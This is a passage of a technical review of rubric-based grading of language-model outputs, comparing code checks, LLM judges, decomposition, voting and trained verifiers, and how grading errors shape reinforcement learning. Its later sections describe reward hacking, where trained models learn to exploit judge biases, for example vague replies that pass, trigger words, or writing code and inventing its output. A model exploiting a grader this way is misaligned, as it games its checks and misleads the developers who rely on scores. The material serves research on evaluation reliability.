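A word counter can enforce a definition of "word" that the user did not intend. Suppose a manager limits replies to 60 words so that they fit on a phone screen. A program that splits text at spaces counts a web address as one word even if it fills three lines. A reply with two such addresses could pass and still run off the screen. A character limit would serve the manager better than a more careful definition of "word".

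Programs written by language models often test for a sign of a quality instead of the quality itself. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), which develops such programs automatically, includes one that checks for unfinished or repetitive reasoning in solutions to competition maths problems. It rejects a solution that contains the word "try" at least 12 times or the phrase "already tried" at least five times. The first rule could easily reject a long, correct solution, and neither rule would catch a repetitive one that uses "attempt" instead.

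Some programs also test only part of a requirement. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured this with 500 faulty tool calls (JSON requests that tell another program what to do). A check that looked only for the expected keys passed 437 of them (87%). Checking the tool's name as well reduced this to 374, and checking the values reduced it to 187. Only an exact comparison with the correct call rejected all 500. The looser checks could be correct for a weaker criterion, such as "has the required fields".

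### Measured error rates

In the available measurements, code checks wrongly fail responses more often than they wrongly pass them. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, compared 100 verdicts from its programs with human verdicts. People agreed with all 53 passes but overturned 8 of the 47 fails. One of the eight responses contained enough connectives, but the program failed it because its word list did not include every valid form.

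On this sample, the programs failed 8 of the 61 responses that met the instruction (13%) and passed none of the 39 that violated it, so their balanced accuracy was about 93%. Because only 39 responses violated the instruction, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 7%.

Programs that check maths and science answers against an expected answer also tend to err by rejecting correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, at least 99% of the maths answers these programs accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the expected answer only in language, formatting or notation.

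Settings can matter as much as the choice of program. In the same review, four configurations of answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewordings. Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. That error would rarely matter for a criterion about a fee or a return rate, but it would be serious for an order number.

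This tendency towards false fails probably does not extend to prohibitions, because the programs in these studies mostly look for something the response should contain. A program that recognises only some forms of what it looks for will wrongly fail some responses when that thing is required and wrongly pass some when it is banned, as will a judge that searches incompletely. A pass on a keyword requirement is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a pass on a keyword ban shows only that the listed words are absent.

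Researchers can easily mistake an error in the checking code for an error by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks, 24 of which caused false fails. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Some checks set thresholds that no solution following the instructions could reach.

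These researchers had tested their checks on a reference solution, but this did not reveal the unreachable thresholds because the reference and the checks could share assumptions. They then solved each case as the instructions prescribed and measured the error. A rubric writer can similarly write a few replies in different styles that should clearly pass, and a few that should fail for different reasons. A wrong verdict on any of them reveals a defect in the check before it affects a score.

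### Programs written during grading

Rubrics with thousands of criteria need too many programs for people to write by hand. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a coding agent turns each rubric into a program and then looks for mismatches between the two. Experts inspect the program item by item, and the agent rewrites it after their revisions.

When code cannot reliably check a subjective criterion, the experts rewrite it as something observable in the file. This makes the verdict repeatable, but the new criterion can measure something different. For example, "The slides are easy to read" might become "no slide has more than 40 words", and a slide with tiny grey text could meet that limit and still be hard to read.

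A judge can also write a program while it grades. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write code, run it and revise their reasoning based on the result. Such a judge can adapt the program to the reply, for example by counting asterisks as bullets if the reply uses them. But nobody reviews a program written for a single verdict, so if the judge misreads a criterion, the code can contain the same mistake.

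The judge can also give a correct program the wrong text. In the system from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, GPT-4.1 passes the response to generated programs. In an analysis of the system's errors, all 23 false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the response instead of copying it, and the altered version met the instruction. Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from GPT-4.1's own verdicts on meaning, and another four occurred after the system failed to produce a program and fell back on a judge.

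Letting the program read the original response directly is a simple fix for the 23 false passes. If the program needs only part of the response, it can check that the extracted passage appears there word for word, as the pipeline for doctors' notes did with quotations.

### Marking instances and counting the marks

Some counts involve both meaning and arithmetic. To grade "gives exactly three examples", someone has to recognise an example, which a program cannot do reliably, and then count, which a judge may do badly. A hybrid check divides the work:

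1. The judge reads the reply and a definition of what counts as one example, and copies out each example it finds.
2. A program confirms that each copied passage occurs in the reply and that no two passages overlap.
3. The program counts the passages and compares the total with three.

The judge doesn't need to be given the required number. If it were, it might stop searching once it had found that many examples, or split one example in two to reach the target.

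The hybrid method doesn't resolve ambiguity about what counts as one example. If the judge marks steam irons and dry irons separately, the program's total is one higher than if the judge groups them. The program counts correctly in both cases, so choosing between the totals requires a clearer definition of an example.

The other remaining error is a missed instance, which the program cannot detect because it counts only what the judge marked. The program can remove duplicate marks, and it prevents the judge from listing 11 items but reporting 12.

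ComplexBench's evaluator is the closest tested system, although its model extracts a whole section instead of marking each item. It disagreed with people on 4.6% of rule-based questions. Wen and colleagues do not separate any errors in extraction from those in the rules or the human answers, so the result does not show how often a model fails to mark an instance. The list of marked passages at least lets a person find such a failure quickly.

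### Assigning the six criteria

The customer-service rubric needs all of these methods.

| Criterion | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Says the refund arrives by 14 March | Judge | The reply can state the date in many ways, and the date could refer to something else |
| Does not mention a competitor | Both | Code finds every listed name, and the judge finds indirect mentions |
| Has exactly three bullet points | Code | Bullets have fixed symbols, and a program does not lose count |
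| Leaves out no step of the refund policy | Judge, with code to combine the verdicts | Each step can appear in many wordings, but all must be present |
| Is laid out under two headings | Code | Markdown headings have a fixed symbol, and a program can detect text above the first one |
| States the correct fee | Both | The judge identifies which amount is the return fee, and code compares it with the price list |

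A search for "14 March" would miss a refund date written as "14/3" and would wrongly accept "The courier will collect your parcel on 14 March". The judge only has to find and understand one sentence, so a program would add little.

The two code checks are exact only after the shop decides whether indented bullets and bold lines count, and whether the program should read the raw text or the formatted page.

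When a program searches a reply for names on a list of competitors, it should send any match to the judge, which can tell the competitor Volt from a 230-volt kettle. If the program finds no match, the judge still has to read the whole reply for indirect mentions. If the rule bans only the word "Brightway", code alone can check it.

For the refund policy, the judge checks each of the four steps separately, as in the method for doctors' notes, and the program returns "met" only if all four are present.

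A judge has to find the return fee because the reply may contain several amounts, including the price of the kettle. A search for "$5" would also match "$50". Once the judge identifies $4 as the return fee in the draft, the program compares it with the $5 on the price list and returns "unmet". When the shop changes its fee, the program can read the new value from the list, so nobody has to rewrite the criterion.

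## Separate calls, smaller questions, reasoning and voting

Developers can also try to make a judge more accurate by changing how they question it. They use "decomposition" for two different changes. One is to grade each criterion, unchanged, in its own call instead of sending the whole rubric at once. The other is to split a single criterion into smaller questions and combine the answers. Splitting changes what the judge has to decide and can make the verdict worse.

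### One criterion per call

Pan and colleagues had two judges grade rubrics in a single call and in separate calls, with and without an explanation before the verdict. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| One call, explanations first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Separate calls, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
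| Separate calls, explanation first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

With explanations, separate calls scored 7.5 points higher than a single call for Qwen and 11.7 points higher for GPT-4.1. But the choice of items favours separate calls. The benchmark kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed in a single call, so at least one single-call verdict was wrong on every item. GPT-4.1 was one of those four models. The gold labels for the easy items were the verdicts that all four gave in separate calls, so the test partly compared GPT-4.1 with its own earlier answers. On these items it scored 95.7% with separate calls and 79.8% with a single call. On the hard items, where two other models had decided the labels, the gain from separate calls fell to 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and was 5.2 points for Qwen.

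Pan and colleagues say separate calls did better on every type of instruction in both sets, but their detailed results include exceptions. On hard items about system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), a single call with explanations beat separate calls by 6.1 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1.

Peng and colleagues tested smaller batches on a fifth of their benchmark. For four of their six judges, the table gives the change in overall balanced accuracy, in points, compared with one criterion per call.

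| Judge | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 3 | Reports, 4 | Coding, 2 per call | Coding, 3 | Coding, 4 | Coding, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

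On research reports, no judge lost more than 1.9 points with four criteria per call. On coding sessions, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. The coding sample is small, with only about 18 criteria on planning, of which about three are unmet if the rate is 17%. Missing one more of those three would lower a judge's planning score by about 17 points and its overall score by about four. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but several judges lost 20 points or more, which is too much for the small sample to explain.

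Peng and colleagues suggest that a batched call divides the judge's attention over evidence scattered through a long transcript. The answer format may also contribute. In a batched call, the judge must return a list with a correctly labelled entry for each criterion, and the researchers substituted random verdicts when a program could not read an answer. One formatting mistake could therefore make several verdicts random. They don't report how often this happened, but unreadable answers can matter for a very small judge. When Lee and colleagues reordered or reformatted parts of the judge's prompt without changing the constraints, Llama 3.2 3B changed its verdict on 10.5% of constraints, or on 27.6% if unreadable answers also counted as changes.

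Separate calls use many input tokens when the material is long. Grading 20 criteria on a 49,400-token transcript takes nearly a million input tokens with one criterion per call, and about 200,000 with five criteria per call.

Neither study reports separate results for how batching affects prohibitions or counts, so it is unknown whether sharing a call worsens grading more for criteria that need a complete search than for those that a single passage can settle.

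### How errors multiply when a criterion is split

Suppose a criterion is that the shop's reply "explains how to pack the kettle, when the refund will arrive and what the return costs". A rubric writer can split it into three questions and have a program combine the answers. Since the criterion joins its parts with "and", the program returns "met" only if all three answers are yes. For "gives a phone number or an email address", one yes is enough. To give partial credit, the writer can assign points to each part.

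Splitting a requirement into separate questions directly addresses the problem of judges accepting part of it as the whole. In the earlier example, a table row had to include an F-test, and the judge passed the row because it looked informative. If the judge had been asked only whether the row included an F-test, it would have had nothing else to give credit for.

However, each extra question is another chance to make a mistake. If ten checks are each 97% accurate and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

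0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

The errors may not be independent. If they always occur together, the figure is 97%, and if they never do, it is 70%.

When "met" requires ten yeses, these errors mostly produce false fails. A response that satisfies all ten parts passes only if the judge grades every part correctly, so it wrongly fails 26% of the time. A response that lacks one part passes only if the judge misses that failure and grades the other nine correctly, which happens about 2% of the time (0.03 × 0.97⁹). If a single yes is enough, the errors mostly produce false passes, and a response that satisfies none of the ten parts wrongly passes 26% of the time.

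The same problem arises if the shop turns "does not mention a competitor" into ten questions, one for each competitor. If each question has a 3% chance of a false alarm, a reply that mentions none of them would fail about a quarter of the time. The shop could remove the false alarms in which the name never appears by asking the judge to quote every mention it reports and having a program check the quotation.

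In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge gets a whole rubric right. They took responses that met every criterion in rubrics from HealthBench and another benchmark, then edited them to violate one or more. When two judges graded each criterion separately, they identified exactly the violated criteria in 12% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the kind of edit. These figures can be this low even when individual verdicts are fairly good. If a rubric had ten criteria and errors were independent, a judge with 88% accuracy on each would get the whole rubric right about 28% of the time. A weighted score is also less sensitive to single errors than this test, because one wrong verdict changes only that criterion's points.

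### When splitting helps and when it hurts

A smaller question can lose information that the judge needs. If a rubric writer splits "compares the return fee with the price of a new kettle" into "states the return fee" and "states the price of a new kettle", a reply could pass both without comparing them.

Qian and colleagues tested whether context helps by arranging each rubric as a tree, with criteria grouped under broader headings. Showing the judge the headings above a criterion raised the share of rubrics graded fully correctly in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. When judges used the headings to decide which groups of criteria to inspect, the share fell in all six comparisons, by up to 7.5 points, because a judge that wrongly skips a heading misses every violation under it.

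Which text the judge splits also matters. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported the candidate, partly supported it or did not support it. An incomplete answer counted as partly supported. The table shows accuracy on 400 candidate answers to questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Of these candidates, 200 were copies of the reference and 200 gave only half of the correct answers.

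| What the judge checks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim in the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The candidate as a whole, with a short rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Each claim in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Each claim in both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Judges that split the candidate answer into claims and checked each one did worse than judges that did not split either text. An incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims, so checking those claims does not reveal what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers this way, but 87% when it checked the answer for each claim in the reference. Judges that split both texts did worse than those that split only the reference.

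In the kettle example, splitting the reply into claims would help a judge detect the wrong $4 fee, and splitting the refund policy into steps would help it detect the missing receipt. Zhang's results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, are consistent with this. The wrong answers there contradicted the reference, and every judge was at least as accurate when it checked each claim in the candidate answer as when it graded the answer whole.

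The prompt for checking candidate claims did not mention completeness, whereas the short rubric did. This probably doesn't explain the result, because on a smaller ASQA sample three versions of the whole-answer prompt all beat three versions of the claim-checking prompt, including one that asked for completeness. The labels are a bigger limitation, because a judge that checks each reference claim repeats almost exactly the test that defined an answer as incomplete. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, claim-checking did slightly better than whole-answer grading for every judge. Splitting the reference is therefore the right choice only if a complete answer must contain everything in the reference.

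Developers also use splitting to write rubrics. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into finer ones and then removes those that overlap or conflict. Its developers found that the refined rubrics made judges more accurate, but because the method both splits and filters, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting.

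Qian and colleagues instead tested whether a rubric built as a tree covers more of what experts consider important than a plain list does. With DeepSeek V4 Flash deciding which criteria matched, the tree covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria and a plain list covered 52.2%. But when they generated plain lists repeatedly, to match the number of calls the tree needed, the average coverage was 56.8%, which reduced the tree's lead to 0.6 points. A plain list's coverage evidently varies by more than that from run to run. With another model matching the criteria, the lead was 2.8 points.

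### Faults in the wording of the criterion

Sometimes the criterion itself is faulty, and better questioning cannot make up for it. Aich and colleagues used expert critiques of 85 rubrics to develop RIFT, a taxonomy of nine types of rubric fault.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | Invoice totals must be correct, but the rubric does not give them |
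| Non-atomic | One ten-point criterion covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, brevity and interest |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric grades only tone and language |
| Rigid | A program must use one particular library, although others would do |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must contain academic citations |
| Redundant | Three criteria each reward clear writing |
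| Hackable | Ten arguments on each side earn full marks, even if they are irrelevant |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The right filename earns five points and the right recommendation earns one |

The first three faults make individual verdicts unreliable. Two careful graders can disagree about "sufficiently detailed", and a judge without the invoice totals has to work them out or guess. With the other faults, the score can mislead even when the judge grades every criterion correctly, as when it fails a haiku for lacking citations.

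In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu added irrelevant sentences to responses and found that scores on HealthBench and WildBench often fell by less than 25% until the additions affected more than 35% of the sentences. The judges may have overlooked the padding, or the rubrics may have had no criterion that penalised it. The total score doesn't show which, so a missing criterion can easily be mistaken for an inattentive judge.

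Splitting a non-atomic criterion fixes it but can create redundant criteria. If "clear, readable and easy to follow" becomes three criteria, a confusing response loses points three times for one fault. Aich and colleagues suggest removing a criterion to test whether it is redundant, which it is if the rubric still covers the same things. Related criteria are not always redundant. For example, a response can be valid JSON and still lack the required keys.

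Language models are not yet good at spotting these faults. Aich and colleagues deliberately introduced eight of the nine into 60 rubrics written by people, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria. A simple statistical classifier using 17 measures of rubric quality was right 75.0% of the time, but it had an advantage, because it was given the change in each measure from the original rubric, whereas Claude saw only one version. Claude's result on ungrounded criteria suggests that a judge may not notice when it is grading a criterion it cannot verify.

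Some automatic measures of rubric quality give higher scores to compound criteria, which need splitting. When the researchers merged criteria, the average relevance per criterion rose because each one covered more of the task. A rubric-writing model that optimises such a measure would therefore tend to produce compound criteria.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In Pan and colleagues' comparison, asking for an explanation before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points. For Qwen, asking for explanations in a single call helped about as much as using separate calls without explanations, and doing both added 16.4 points. As with separate calls, GPT-4.1's gain may be inflated, because the models that produced the labels had also written explanations.

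Lee and colleagues tested newer models with a built-in reasoning mode and sent all the constraints in one call. They measured correctness by F1 averaged over the labels "yes", "partial" and "no", and instability by the share of constraints whose verdict changed at least once in five runs.

| Judge | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning | Unstable without reasoning | Unstable with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
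| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 | 0.569 | 7.4% | 14.8% |

All four judges became more correct by this measure, but three became less stable. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how judges resolve borderline cases. A judge that writes a different argument on each run can reach a different conclusion about a partly met constraint. If most of those conclusions are right, combining several runs should help, though the study did not test this.

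Accuracy can hide the benefit of reasoning because most constraints in this benchmark are met. With reasoning, Gemini's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.6%, even though its F1 improved.

### Strict and lenient prompts

Peng and colleagues compared their normal prompt with the strict one described earlier and with a flexible one that accepted equivalent wording. If a judge is too lenient, the strict prompt should improve its grading and the flexible one should make it worse. Two judges, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, fit this pattern on coding sessions. They gained the most from the strict prompt and lost 5.2 and 5.6 points, respectively, with the flexible one.

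The other four did not. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 did worse with both prompts, while Seed 2.0 Pro did slightly better with both. Their original strictness may have been about right, or the small sample may have produced some of the changes. On research reports, neither prompt changed any judge's score by more than 4.0 points.

The two largest gains came from the weakest judges on coding, which fits Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. But Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, had the largest loss with the strict prompt. A prompt that improves one judge therefore needs retesting before use with another.

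### Voting

Peng and colleagues also repeated each call and took the majority verdict. Averaged over the six judges, voting changed the overall score by the following number of points compared with a single call.

| Material | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Coding sessions | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.6 |

Most of the gain came with three to five votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained most on coding, where five votes added 4.3 points. The gains were small because voting removes random errors but not consistent ones.

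Majority voting can lower a judge's score, as it did for gpt-oss-120b on coding sessions. Most of the judge's nine calls were right on 80.2% of criteria and wrong on the other 19.8%, where a single call was right only 10.5% of the time. Voting reduced accuracy on those criteria to 6.5% with three votes and 2.4% with seven. It was zero with nine, but only because the researchers had used the same nine calls to sort the criteria. With nine votes, the judge's overall score was 3.6 points lower than with a single call, because voting had removed its occasional correct answers on criteria it usually misgraded.

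Combining different judges could correct one judge's consistent errors if the others don't share them. The low overlap between leading judges' errors makes this plausible, but a simple majority may not be enough. When Pan and colleagues' four models still disagreed, their majority verdict matched human labels 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone matched them 79.9% of the time. When two reasoning models reviewed the four explanations, agreement with human labels was 85.4%, but this method discarded the items on which the two reviewers disagreed, and the remaining items were probably easier.

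### Judges trained for verification

Unlike voting, training can change the judge's usual verdict. A developer can collect criteria and responses with human verdicts, then train a model to reproduce those verdicts. AdvancedIF (He and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmarks from which Pan and colleagues took their criteria, introduced a training method for instruction following that uses a verifier trained this way.

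A trained verifier could learn, for example, that a well-meant mention of a competitor still violates a ban. But it would also learn any consistent mistakes in the labels. If the people or models that labelled the data regularly missed faint allusions to a competitor, the verifier would learn to miss them too.

Specialised judges may also do poorly on criteria unlike those in their training data. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which leading general-purpose models generalised better than fine-tuned judges. A fair test of a trained verifier should therefore use human-labelled examples of kinds of criteria absent from its training data, and report the rates of false passes and false fails separately for each kind.

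## What grading errors do to training

When a developer uses rubric scores as rewards, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the judge grades each one. Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares each reward with the others for that prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

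Grading errors affect training when they change how responses score relative to each other. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge passes every response on a criterion, all the rewards rise equally, so the criterion has no effect on what the model learns.

### How errors shrink an incentive

Suppose a response meets a criterion with probability p. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of met criteria that the judge passes, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of unmet criteria that it passes. The expected verdict is then

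TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

If a response complies with probability p, a perfect judge's expected verdict is p, and an imperfect judge's is FPR + (TPR − FPR)p. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which removes the constant FPR, so grading errors multiply the incentive to comply by TPR − FPR. This factor is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A balanced accuracy of 56%, slightly above what the simple judges achieved on omissions from doctors' notes, leaves 12% of the incentive. A balanced accuracy of 95%, about that of the best judge on research reports, leaves 90%.

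If the factor differs between criteria, it also changes their relative importance. In the kettle rubric, including every step of the refund policy is worth three points and using two headings is worth one. If balanced accuracy is 56% on the steps and 95% on the headings, the expected gains are 0.36 and 0.90 points. Training would then reward the headings 2.5 times as much as the steps, although the rubric gives the steps three times the weight.

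A developer who knew both error rates could replace each verdict v with (v − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which has an expected value of p. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their corrections, which use separate rates for false passes and false fails, improved training on reasoning tasks (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*). But if TPR − FPR is only 0.12, the formula above magnifies the random variation in the verdicts more than eightfold.

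Even if grading errors aren't corrected, a small positive incentive can be enough for a model to learn, because random errors tend to cancel out over many responses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which wrong answers die out if the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate is positive, and take over if it is negative. As long as this difference is positive, errors mainly slow learning down. A judge that reverses more than half of its verdicts on a penalty criterion would make it negative. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment with this kind of reversal, in which negating the rubrics reduced a trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9.

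Experiments with random errors mostly support this analysis. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the unit tests that graded a model's code. The model's peak score was 0.892 with 5% false passes and 5% false fails. It was still 0.864 with 50% false passes and 30% false fails, which leave only 0.20 of the incentive. However, most of these figures come from single runs, and a peak score does not show how long the model took to reach it. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In another experiment, cited in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

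### When errors depend on the response

The derivation assumes that the judge has one error rate for all responses that fail a criterion and one for all responses that meet it. If the judge passes some failing responses more often than others, training can favour those responses.

Suppose the kettle shop's model tries to list every refund step and succeeds in 30% of its attempts. The judge passes 95% of the complete lists (its TPR) and 5% of the incomplete ones (its FPR), so the chance that an attempt passes is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.3, or 32%. Sometimes the model writes "Please follow all the steps in our refund policy" instead. This reply lists no steps, but the judge passes it 60% of the time, so training favours it over an attempt to list them.

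A test before training might not reveal how often the judge passes vague replies. If they make up 5% of the failing replies at the start, the judge's overall false-positive rate is about 8% and its balanced accuracy is about 94%. As vague replies become more common, the false-positive rate climbs towards 60%. Reliably listing every step would earn the model more, with an expected verdict of 0.95, but the model might stop trying before it became good at this.

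*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested grading errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can solve exactly. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did some systematic errors that failed correct answers. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Consistent false passes did more damage. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model could add "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start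 of training and whether it goes together with correct answers.

The same study shows that a checker with a lower error rate can be worse for training. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance above or below the correct one, performance levelled off early. Accepting wrong answers on only one side halved the range that passed, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

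### Training with inexpensive judges

Plesner and colleagues argue that post-training tolerates erroneous rewards well enough for developers to use cheap judges. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench, whose rubrics experts wrote. They injected no errors, so all of them came from the judges' own grading. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges, checking the verdicts and grading the trained models' answers.

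Models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge tested. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, at an estimated grading cost 98.8% below that of the reference judges. An even cheaper selection rule left an average gap of 2.7 points, but on the full HealthBench set the gap was 6.2 points and the models achieved only 46% of the improvement. Plesner and colleagues identified both choices after seeing the results. They never trained a model with a reference judge, so the best possible score is unknown.

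The table shows results on hard HealthBench questions for seven of the twelve judges. The TPR − FPR values are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training judge | Accuracy | TPR − FPR | Score of 8B model | Score of 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.71 | 34 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81% | 0.61 | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.58 | 34 | 27 |
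| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 0.55 | 29 | 22 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.33 | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.08 | 21 | 3 |
| No training | – | – | 16 | 8 |

Much of this fits the simple derivation. Qwen3 Next 80B preserved only about a third of the incentive, yet the 8B model trained with it did as well as the one trained with Qwen3 235B. With LFM2 24B, which preserved almost none, the 8B model still improved somewhat, but the 1.7B model collapsed to responses about one token long.

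The two other Qwen judges in the table do not fit the pattern. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B had nearly the same accuracy and the same TPR − FPR, but the 8B model scored 8 after training with Qwen3 8B as judge and 29 with Qwen3 235B. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Self-grading alone cannot explain the gap, because training with Qwen3 8B as judge also left the 1.7B model below its starting score. Average error rates were evidently not enough to predict the outcome.

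The study does not test whether the models learned to exploit particular grading errors. On PRBench, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, which could reflect fuller answers, padding or both.

### When training exploits the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a weak judge misdirected training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, they compared the judge's verdicts with those of three leading models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

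With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Among criteria that the judge had newly begun to pass, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. With gpt-oss-120b, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A rising share of wrong new passes does not by itself prove exploitation. Once a model stops making real progress, it earns fewer new passes that are correct, so the wrong ones make up a larger share even if the judge errs at a constant rate. The widening gap between the two scores is better evidence. Under constant error rates, the judge's average verdict exceeds the true rate p by

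FPR − (1 − TPR + FPR)p

which falls as the model improves. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 25% to 36%, so the gap should have narrowed. That it widened suggests that the model moved towards responses the judge wrongly passes, unless it got worse on the criteria the judge grades least accurately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also treats a growing gap between a training judge and a stronger judge as the sign of reward hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge could not create one.

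HealthBench, an independent test graded by GPT-4.1, confirmed that some quality was lost. The medical model trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The longer training erased about a fifth of the gain, though Mahmoud and colleagues give a quarter, and the model still finished better than it started. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b finished at 31.6.

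### Why the two results differ

Whether errors are random or systematic explains much of the difference between experiments with injected errors, but not the difference between these two studies. Both used real judges, whose errors are at least partly systematic. Training length is a more likely explanation. Plesner and colleagues measured their HealthBench results at step 99, and the two studies used a similar number of prompts per step. At step 100, the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with weak and strong judges differed by only about one point on HealthBench, well within the range of gaps that Plesner and colleagues report. By step 450, they differed by 3.9 points. A developer could find a cheap judge adequate in a short run and discover its weaknesses only in a longer one.

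Controlled experiments also suggest that models can take time to exploit a judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a rubric judge and trained models against it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the models exploited only six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. A bias therefore does harm only if the model happens to produce responses that trigger it.

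### Whether the type of criterion matters

None of the training studies discussed here varies the judge's error rate by type of criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong passes by the judge's apparent mistake. In 36.0% the judge passed a response that met only part of the requirement, in 34.6% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it matched the response to the requirement too loosely, for example by topic. The proportions were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes. Most of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, so we can learn little about prohibitions from these figures.

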